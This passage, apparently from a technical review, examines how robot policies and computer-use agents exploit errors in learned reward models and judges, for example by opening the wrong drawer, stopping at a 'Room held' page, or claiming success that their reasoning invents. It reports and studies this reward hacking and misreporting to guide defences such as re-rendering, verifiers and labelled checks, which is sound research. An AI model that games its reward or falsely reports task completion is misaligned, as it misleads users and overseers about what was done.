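*CriticHack* explains the results with a rule that predicts which outcomes will become more common. Many training methods limit how far a policy can move from where it started. One way to write this is to maximise

(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old one's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference, so a smaller β gives stronger optimisation. The best policy gives each possible attempt a probability proportional to its probability under the old policy times e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward.

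To get the new share of an outcome, such as "opened the wrong drawer", add up the new probabilities of all attempts with that outcome. When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the sum simplifies to

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (outcome's mean reward − overall mean reward) / β]

The bracket is greater than 1 exactly when the outcome's mean reward is above the overall mean. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores better than the average attempt, even if it scores no better than success.

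On the drawer task, Robometer gave average scores of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all attempts. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. The table uses the full formula and treats each attempt as having the average score for its outcome. The strength of optimisation, 1/β, is set to 2 to roughly match the measured improvement in success.

| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
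|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Predicted by the formula | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| Measured after Robometer training | 27% | 25% | 48% |

A more careful calculation using the individual scores of all 512 attempts predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula can only change how often the policy does things it already did, but training also creates new behaviour, which may be why the formula underestimated the wrong-object failures.

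Under strong optimisation, the attempts with the very highest scores matter more than the average. If those attempts are wrong-object failures, they eventually displace successes too. This happened in a more restricted set of experiments, where the policy stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 noise sequences to feed into it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53, and successes fell from 10 to 4. An engineer would at least notice this kind of failure, because the success rate drops sharply.

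Exploitation did not always occur. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 combinations of run and test condition in the restricted experiments. They did not clearly increase in any of the six drawer runs that used LIV, an older image-text similarity model, as the reward.

### Predicting errors before training

The drawer calculation explains a result the researchers already had. Their stacking experiments are a better test because the researchers recorded their predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and when the researchers swapped the two cubes, it largely kept reaching for the same place. The policy could therefore stack either cube, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for stacking the right cube and stacking the wrong one.

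Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of two positions, regardless of which cube was there. With a decoy of nearly the same red in that position, stacks that wrongly used the decoy averaged 0.67 and correct stacks averaged 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training on Robometer's scores would increase wrong stacks. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, whereas training on ground-truth success eliminated them.

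Swapping the cubes put the correct one in the favoured position, and the researchers predicted no increase in wrong stacks. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and task success rose to 88%. In a third set-up, the correct cube was in the first position again, but training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the red one more clearly, and the policy chose the same position for both decoys. The researchers predicted that the blue decoy would lead the policy to choose the correct cube's position. Wrong stacks again fell to zero, and success reached 84%.

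These results are strong evidence for the rule, but they also show that its predictions depend on choosing the right comparison. In the swapped set-up, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts. Someone who used the drawer task's comparison would have predicted an increase. To apply the rule to a new task, an engineer must work out which attempts the policy can substitute for one another.

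### Errors within the policy's reach

Language models trained against automatic answer checkers show a similar pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these checkers and separates random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. A policy can exploit a systematic false positive, but only if it produces the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

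Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled study in which researchers planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the error. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the reward advantage it gave. In *CriticHack*'s approximation, an outcome's share likewise grows, in percentage points, by its old share multiplied by its advantage over the average.

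The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. A robot policy might still exploit one. If it succeeds in 17% of attempts and its other failures earn almost nothing, a state that only looks successful but is rewarded half the time earns far more than the policy's average attempt. Weak policies may therefore be especially likely to learn to produce such states.

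### When the detector also ends the episode

Most of *CriticHack*'s experiments use the detector only as a reward at the end of an attempt, but Robometer's recipe also uses it to decide when to stop the attempt. On the drawer attempts from the restricted experiments, the detector accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also accepted the failures earlier. The average stop came at step 236 of 300 for accepted wrong-object failures and step 295 for accepted successes. The timing is coarse because Robometer evaluated only eight frames per attempt. The upper drawer starts partly open, which may help explain why the wrong-object attempts looked finished sooner.

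The recipe penalises each step, so an episode that stops 59 steps sooner loses about 30 fewer points if the progress estimate stays around 0.5. The recipe therefore favoured wrong-object failures more than the final success probability alone did. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong-object failure 12.5% of the time under the recipe, compared with 19.5% when the final success probability was the reward.

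In the three training runs with the recipe, however, the stop affected only the calculated return. These runs show that an early stop can reward the wrong behaviour, but not what happens when it also cuts off the robot's experience. Some policies also learned to open both drawers. Attempts that succeeded but also opened the upper drawer rose by 5.1 points after Robometer training without the recipe. If the robot opened the upper drawer first, a real stop could have ended some of these attempts before they succeeded, but *CriticHack* doesn't test how often this would happen.

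### Testing the starting policy's failures

An engineer can apply the growth rule before training. The starting policy makes a few hundred attempts, someone labels the outcomes, and the reward model scores them. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, the engineer should expect training to make those failures more common. In the experiments, this check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the attempts from video.

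The check was correct in all nine of *CriticHack*'s main experiments, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. It also showed a problem in videos of the starting policy on the real arm, where Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts.

All nine experiments come from one research group and two tasks, so the perfect record may not hold elsewhere. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to label, and it can miss rare ones. Suppose a look-alike occurs in 0.5% of attempts and scores 0.9, while everything else scores 0.2. A check of 120 attempts has a 55% chance of including none. According to the formula, the look-alike would rise to only 2% of attempts with 1/β at 2, but to 85% with 1/β at 10. A longer or more aggressive training run therefore needs a check with more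 attempts, and probably a second check partway through.

Training for fewer rounds doesn't solve the problem. In the second drawer experiment, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success also rose over those rounds, so stopping early would have given up much of the improvement.

The researchers also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but this made the ranking worse. A randomly chosen success then outscored a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 19% of the time, because Robometer gave successful attempts an even higher score for the wrong instruction.

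### Putting the other objects back

A more successful remedy removes the evidence that misleads the detector. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position in each of the eight moments that Robometer will judge. It then renders the images again and gives them to Robometer with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show the upper drawer as it was at the start and the middle drawer still shut. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

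Policies trained on these scores did about as well as those trained on the ground truth. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. In the stacking set-up where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the three policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on Robometer's ordinary scores.

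Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back didn't help. In three stacking runs that did this, the policies made between 47 and 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, failed too, but because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so nearly all of them lost their reward. After training, the policy succeeded only 25 times in 512 attempts.

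The method needs a simulator that can restore objects to earlier positions, so it can't be used directly when a robot learns in the real world. It also needs a list of the objects the instruction names. It removes the reward for moving the wrong object but doesn't penalise the robot for moving it, because the detector never receives an image of the result. A robot that opens the middle drawer and damages the upper one could receive full reward. Re-rendering also doesn't help with failures that involve the right object, such as when a hand in front of a cube only seems to be holding it.

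### Training on failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models for robots are too lenient because their training data contains too few real failures. They tested three models on recordings that human evaluators had scored: ReWiND, which learns from demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them; Generative Value Learning with GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine. When the models ranked pairs of attempts at picking up and placing objects, their rankings matched the human ones 72% to 77% of the time. On tool-use tasks, the match fell to between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

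Two of their examples show that an unwanted event can fail to lower the score. In one, a robot has to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hits the bowl, but all three models still give the attempt high scores. In the other, a robot spills some of the nuts it is pouring onto a plate, and the scores from two of the models keep rising.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference, but adding images of real failures raised agreement by about eight points on the simpler tasks. On the hardest tasks, agreement rose by about ten points only when the examples included a score for every moment of the failed attempt. The examples came from the same tasks as the attempts being judged, so the gains might be smaller on a new task. No policy was trained against the improved scores, so the experiment doesn't show how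 much exploitation they would prevent.

Tian and colleagues argue that general vision-language models still need examples of failure because the web material they were trained on, though vast and including accidents, rarely shows which robot behaviour people would reject. In response to the objection that cameras miss information such as force and touch, they say that the human evaluators managed without it. That is a fair reply for spilled nuts, but it is weaker for a peg that isn't quite seated. An engineer could also have a detector estimate its own uncertainty, but measuring how often it accepts failures would still require failures to test it on.

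Failure data has to include the kinds of mistakes the detector needs to reject, though. A video of a robot picking up a cup does little to help a detector learn which of three drawers to check. Robometer was trained on real failures and on videos paired with the wrong instruction, yet it still accepted the wrong drawer. Liang and colleagues note that to reject a wrong object, a detector needs either negative examples of that mistake or the ability to work out the right object from the instruction. *CriticHack* recommends hard negatives in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

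Some evidence suggests that this works for a single task. The researchers trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts, 91 of them successful. Three quarters of the attempts came from policies in training, including some that had trained against learned rewards, so they were likely to contain the mistakes such policies make. With this classifier as the reward, the second starting policy's success rate rose by 15.8 points. The change in its wrong-object failures, −1.2 points, was again within the margin of error. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's added no measurable benefit. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could plausibly label 384 videos.

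### SOLE-R1's resistance to exploitation

*SOLE-R1* makes the strongest claim that a general reward model can resist exploitation. The model writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video, then gives a progress estimate between −100 and 100. In the experiments, robots began with random actions and learned only from these estimates. They reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with seven when GPT-5 provided the reward.

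When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reward, many policies received high progress scores while failing the task. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 more often received low scores when they failed, which means that they hadn't found a way to score well without doing the task, but also hadn't received enough guidance to learn it. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and classified 9% of SOLE-R1's errors as imagined successes, compared with 42% for GPT-5 and 38% for Gemini 3 Pro. SOLE-R1 more often made the opposite mistake of missing a brief event, such as a latch opening.

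The model's training data seems to be part of the reason. For simulated examples, the researchers inserted random actions into expert demonstrations, so the training videos showed robots drifting off course and sometimes recovering. When they removed these videos and kept only demonstrations and partly reversed copies, policies exploited the model substantially more often. This is better evidence than the prompting experiment by Tian and colleagues, because policies trained against both versions of the model. Removing the written explanations made the scores flatter and noisier but not easier to exploit.

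These results don't settle whether SOLE-R1 would pass *CriticHack*'s test. Comparing reported with real progress is good at finding policies that score well and achieve nothing, but *CriticHack*'s policies became better at the task while learning to open the wrong drawer. Random detours are also unlikely to produce many videos of a robot skilfully handling the wrong object. More encouragingly, *SOLE-R1* reports that the model could distinguish correct from incorrect grasps and placements in recordings with unfamiliar objects, though those recordings didn't come from policies that had trained against it. The model also raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 2% to a median of 12% in a cluttered scene with an ambiguous instruction. The paper cautions that policies can still exploit the model's errors in unfamiliar situations.

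### Measuring outcomes during training

Whatever the reward model, an engineer can check the policy during training with a measure that doesn't depend on that model, such as simulator state, a sensor on the drawer or a person watching videos. The engineer has to count specific kinds of failure as well as successes, because the success rate rose in *CriticHack*'s main experiments whether or not wrong-object failures also rose. It helps to record every time the robot opens the upper drawer, even in successful attempts. Upper-drawer openings rose by 15.7 points under Robometer training, compared with 5.0 under the ground-truth reward.

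An engineer would need about 200 labelled attempts before training and another 200 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong-object failures from 14% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting these attempts is easy in simulation. On a physical robot with 300-step episodes at 30 steps a second, 400 attempts take a little over an hour of movement, plus the time needed to reset the drawers after each one.

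## Judges of task completion for agents that use computers

An agent that uses a computer sees screenshots or the text of web pages, and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. It usually ends its attempt with a special action, often with a message such as "I have booked your room". A learned judge then reviews the record of the attempt, which may include the screenshots, actions and closing message, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward.

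Because the agent has already stopped in this arrangement, a false positive rewards it for stopping too early rather than cutting the attempt short. Training then makes the agent more likely to declare completion at the same point next time. The judge can instead check the declaration before the attempt ends and send the agent back to work if it finds the task unfinished. The judge's errors then have different consequences.

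### A booking that looks finished

Suppose the instruction is "Book a double room at the Harbour Hotel for two nights from 12 June, with free cancellation, for under £300". The agent finds the hotel, picks a rate and enters the guest's name. The next page shows the hotel, the dates, a total of £284 and a green tick beside the words "Room held". The agent says it has booked the room and stops.

The hotel has no booking. The "Confirm" button is below the visible part of the page, and the hold lapses in 15 minutes. The agent also chose a non-refundable rate eight steps earlier, which the last page doesn't mention. Whether a judge can detect these two mistakes depends on what it receives:

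| Evidence | Booking not confirmed | Wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | Easy to miss, because the page looks like a confirmation | Not visible |
| Closing message | Wrongly reports a booking | Not mentioned |
| List of actions | No click on "Confirm" | A click on a rate, perhaps recorded only as screen coordinates |
| All screenshots | No confirmation page | "Non-refundable" visible on the rate page |
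| The hotel's records | No booking | No booking to inspect |

Stopping at the "Room held" page can earn an agent more reward than finishing the booking. Suppose the agent gets stuck on the remaining steps in 20% of attempts, and the judge accepts every real booking but also accepts the "Room held" page 90% of the time. Stopping there earns the reward in 90% of attempts, while continuing earns it in 80%. The look-alike earns more here even without discounting, which it needed in the drawer example.

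### Four systems that trained on a judge's verdicts

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a judge to choose which of its own actions an agent should learn to imitate. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a judge's verdict as the reward for reinforcement learning on Android phones. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a dedicated judge for websites. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce its judge's false positives.

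| System | What the judge receives besides the instruction | Measured error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Actions and last screenshot, or all screenshots when grading steps | 18–26% of verdicts on websites, 7–10% on Android | 16% to 27% (Android) |
| Bai and colleagues | The current screen | 2.8-point average gap in success rates | 17.7% to 67.2% |
| Qi and colleagues | Actions and the code of the last page | About 20% of verdicts | 20.6% to 42.4% |
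| Yang and colleagues | All screenshots | 38.5% of accepted attempts had failed | 17.7% to 20.2% |

The agents, tasks and error measures differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

In the first system, the judge graded each step, and the agent trained on the steps that seemed to advance the task. On Android, this raised its score from 15 to 26 out of 96 test tasks. Training on its own attempts without this filter raised the score only to about 19, so most of the gain seems to have come from the judge's selection. On iPhone tasks, the score rose from 8 to 14 out of 52 with the filter and to 11 without it.

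On websites, the judges were right at most 82.1% of the time. A program that always answered "failed" would have been right about 85% of the time, because the agent they judged succeeded in only about 15% of its attempts. Some of the judges' apparent errors may have been correct verdicts, since the benchmark's checking scripts reject some valid successes. On Android, where people supplied the reference verdicts, Pan and colleagues also found that about 36% of the human demonstrations they checked had failed. Stopping early was one of the common reasons, so imitating such demonstrations could teach an agent to stop early even without a faulty judge.

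DigiRL gives a reward of 1 at the end of an attempt if Gemini 1.5 Pro judges it successful, and 0 otherwise. In both DigiRL and WebRL, an attempt ends when the agent completes the task or exceeds the step limit. If the judge decides when the task is complete, a false positive could also end the attempt too early, as it can on a robot.

The 2.8-point figure for DigiRL compares overall success rates, not individual verdicts. If a judge wrongly accepts ten attempts and wrongly rejects ten others, the errors cancel out and the two rates match. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for another judge, WebJudge. It disagreed with human judges on about 15% of attempts, but the success rates based on its verdicts differed from those based on human verdicts by only 3.8 points on average.

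DigiRL's gain is probably real, even though the judge that trained the agent also scored it. People checked the results and found similar success rates for almost all the agents. When an agent had several training runs, they checked the run with the highest automatic score, where exploitation of the judge would most likely have shown up.

WebRL's judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters, counts an attempt as successful if "yes" is a more probable output than "no". The judge agreed with people on 79.4% of 100 attempts, while GPT-4 agreed with them on 71.2% when given the same input. WebRL keeps only attempts judged successful for later rounds of training, so the agent can train on a false positive more than once.

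The agent in WebRL started at 4.8%, but imitating human demonstrations had already raised its score to 20.6%, which is the fairer baseline for the reinforcement learning. The final score of 42.4% comes from a separate benchmark with 165 tasks. The agent improved greatly even though a fifth of the judge's verdicts were wrong. However, Qi and colleagues also changed the learning algorithm and generated new tasks from the agent's failures, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the judge.

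### ZeroGUI's unanimous vote

ZeroGUI uses the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B as its judge. The judge receives every screenshot but none of the agent's messages, which may report a success that never happened. ZeroGUI queries the judge four times, with some randomness in its answers, and gives the reward only if all four verdicts are "success".

Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of attempts by hand to compare versions of the judge, then trained an agent with each version. They report precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall, the share of successes that the judge accepted. The table converts these into the number of attempts accepted per 100 successes in the sample. The last column shows the agent's success rate on tasks in three desktop programs.

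| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Agent after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's messages | 75 | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 62 | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, unanimous vote | 51 | 32 | 27.2% |

The agent improved most with the judge that missed the most successes. The 1.6-point gaps between successive judges are weak evidence on their own, because success rates in the main experiments varied by about a point between repeated tests. But the order of the judges fits the idea that false positives harm training more than missed successes do.

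The learning rule helps to explain why. For each task, the program runs a group of 64 attempts and gives every step of an attempt the same score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the agent's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose 16 attempts complete the hotel booking, 16 stop at the "Room held" page, and 32 fail in obvious ways. The table shows the average advantage for each outcome.

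| Judge | Booking completed | Stopped at "Room held" | Obvious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accepts every "Room held" page | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Misses half of the real bookings | +1.13 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

When the judge misses half of the real bookings, the agent gets a weaker signal to finish the task but still learns to do so. The false positives encourage the agent to stop early instead of discouraging it, because stopping early now gets the same reward as booking the room. This could get worse, because ZeroGUI drops any task on which all attempts receive the same verdict. If the agent always stopped at "Room held" and the judge always accepted it, the task would look solved and the agent would not be trained on it any further.

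A vote removes only errors that vary from one query to the next, as does a rule that requires several positive verdicts in a row. If the judge wrongly accepts the "Room held" page on 95% of queries, all four votes will accept it 81% of the time, even if the errors are independent. A real success that the judge recognises 90% of the time will pass all four votes only 66% of the time.

Practice on automatically generated tasks raised the agent's success rate only slightly, from 17.7% to 18.2%, on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. The rate reached 20.2% only after the agent had also practised on the test tasks themselves, with the judge's verdicts as the reward.

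Thirty of the OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to report failure. Judging from the published averages, the agent handled about 90% of these correctly before training and about 70% afterwards, even though it improved on the other tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge lacked the software knowledge needed to recognise an impossible task. In the three-program test, adding impossible tasks to the training set raised the share of impossible tasks handled correctly from 22.1% to 41.3%.

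### Testing the judges

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by four web agents, each labelled by experts as a success or a failure. None of the 12 judges tested on these attempts reached 70% precision. The table compares some of these judges with the scripts that the original benchmarks use to check results.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
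| GPT-4o with the text structure of the last page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the last screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the text structure of the last page | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, based on Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Benchmark scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |

A judge's false positive rate can't be calculated from its precision alone, because precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. But comparing the success rates found by experts and by the judge sometimes gives a lower limit. On the WebArena websites, experts found that the agent based on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in 33.3% of attempts, while GPT-4o judged that it succeeded in 52.6%. GPT-4o must therefore have accepted at least 29% of the failed attempts, and more if it missed any real successes.

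These models are old by late-2026 standards, but developers still use some of them. *Weblica* (2026) describes an agent that trains on GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o also selected 51,700 successful attempts for the agent to imitate before reinforcement learning began. It agreed with people 88% of the time, but that figure doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

The judges in AgentRewardBench also received the agent's reasoning, and they seem to have relied on it heavily. GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% with the last screenshot and 60.7% with no view of the page. With both the screenshot and the page's text structure, its precision was 62.1%, lower than with the screenshot alone.

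Lù and colleagues give examples of how GPT-4o went wrong:

- A user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent left the cereal in the shopping cart and stopped. The judge's explanation stated that the agent had bought it.
- An agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then claimed success in its reasoning. The judge repeated the claim.
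- An agent opened the product in the first row of a page instead of the second. Its reasoning described the product as being in the second row, and the judge accepted that description.
- An agent found the travel time a user had asked for, then reported that the task was impossible. The judge counted the attempt as a success because the travel time had appeared on the screen.

The cereal case involves the same mistake as stopping at "Room held", which is declaring the task complete too early. The benchmark's labels don't separate this mistake from other failures, so they don't show how common it is.

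The judges were even worse at detecting unwanted side effects, such as buying extra products. Only about 7% of the side effects that GPT-4o mini reported were real.

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to avoid missing requirements by splitting the judgment into three steps. First, a model lists the key points of the instruction. For a hotel booking, these would be the room type, the dates, free cancellation, the price limit and the booking itself. The model then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those above a threshold. Finally, the model judges the attempt from the key points, the chosen screenshots and the actions. WebJudge could catch an agent that booked a non-refundable rate, but only if the model lists free cancellation as a key point and scores the screenshot of the rate page above the threshold.

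WebJudge also leaves out the agent's closing message because Xue and colleagues found that it often contained false claims. This omission matters little for a booking, but if the user asked a question, the answer is in that message and the judge can't check it. Giving the judge the answer as a claim to verify against the screenshots would probably be better.

A lenient judge can also make agents look better than they are. Developers reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a popular set of web tasks. Human graders found that the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark that accompanies WebJudge. Xue and colleagues attribute the higher WebVoyager rates to both the automatic judge and easy tasks. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample from WebVoyager.

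Longer tasks make evidence of success or failure harder to find. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on 523 successful and 850 unsuccessful attempts at long tasks, where the decisive details may be scattered across hundreds of screenshots. For example, an agent may finish a design properly but give it the wrong specifications.

### Checking the records instead of the screen

A computer stores the results of an agent's work, so a program can often inspect them directly. If the agent's task is to book a hotel room, the program could search the hotel's database for a booking with the right name, dates and rate, without relying on a page that says "Room held".

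Scripts that check whether a task is complete tend to miss successes, because the people who write them can't foresee every acceptable result. In AgentRewardBench, one script rejected the answer "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because it accepted only the park's name. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of the scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. Two reviewers found no failures among the attempts that the scripts had accepted, but one found 37 successes that the scripts had wrongly rejected and the other found 35, with 34 in common.

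Human labels can be wrong too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts from AgentRewardBench that were labelled successful and concluded that eight had failed. In one, the agent had to open an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. The paper calls 8 out of 30 a false positive rate, but it is the share of positive labels that were wrong. With so few attempts, the true share could be from about 12% to 46%.

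*Fara-1.5* (2026) trains an agent on two kinds of website and judges its attempts differently on each. On artificial sites, where the developers control the database, a program lists every row that changed during the attempt, and a language model judges whether the changes match the instruction "and nothing else". This check would catch a second booking as well as a missing one. On live sites, where the developers cannot access the database, several language models write a list of requirements for the task and grade the attempt step by step. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found that judges agreed less with people on how well an agent had worked than on whether it had succeeded.

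The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the computer itself after the agent stops. In one case, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other judges accepted the attempt, but the verifier found the extra clips in the device's media storage. In another case, the same two judges wrongly rejected an agent's attempt to queue songs in a certain order, while the verifier confirmed the order from the music player's database.

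Sometimes only a recording is available. In another of *VeriCUA*'s cases, an agent recommended a park, and two of three judges accepted its answer even though a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. These examples were selected, so they show what such a verifier can catch but not how often it does.

### When the judge can refuse the stop

A judge can also check an agent's work while the agent is in use. Pan and colleagues tested this on websites with Reflexion, a technique in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again. Whenever the judge rejected an attempt, the agent started over, up to three times. With GPT-4V as the judge, the agent's success rate rose from about 16% to 20%, a relative increase of 29%.

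In a preliminary finding, Pan and colleagues report that false negatives seemed to do more harm than false positives when a judge decides whether an agent should try again. If the judge accepts a failure, the agent only loses the chance to retry, but if it rejects a success, the agent has to repeat a task it had already completed, and nearly always fails. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in training, where false positives did more harm.

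How much such a check helps therefore depends on how good the agent already is. Suppose the judge sends back 70% of failures and 20% of successes, a second try rescues 15% of the failures, and every success that the judge sends back turns into a failure. The changes in success rate, in percentage points, would be:

| Agent's success rate before the check | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net change |
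|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +8.9 | −3.0 | +5.9 |
| 60% | +4.2 | −12.0 | −7.8 |

The same judge helps the weak agent but harms the strong one. This result would change if the agent continued from where it had stopped instead of starting over. An agent that stopped at the "Room held" page, for example, may only need to scroll down and click "Confirm". If second tries succeeded on 60% of the failures, the strong agent would gain 4.8 points overall, even if it still failed every task that the judge wrongly sent back.

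If a judge wrongly rejects a completed task, the error can cause harm outside the computer. For example, an agent that has already booked a room may book a second one when the judge sends it back. To prevent this, the software could have the agent check existing bookings before it acts again, and the judge could name the requirement it marked as unmet instead of just returning "not complete".

The software also has to limit how often the agent can declare completion, because every check is another chance of a false positive. If each check has a 29% chance of accepting an unfinished booking and errors are independent, three declarations would get the booking accepted 64% of the time. Requiring new evidence, such as a confirmation number, before each check would make repeated declarations less useful.
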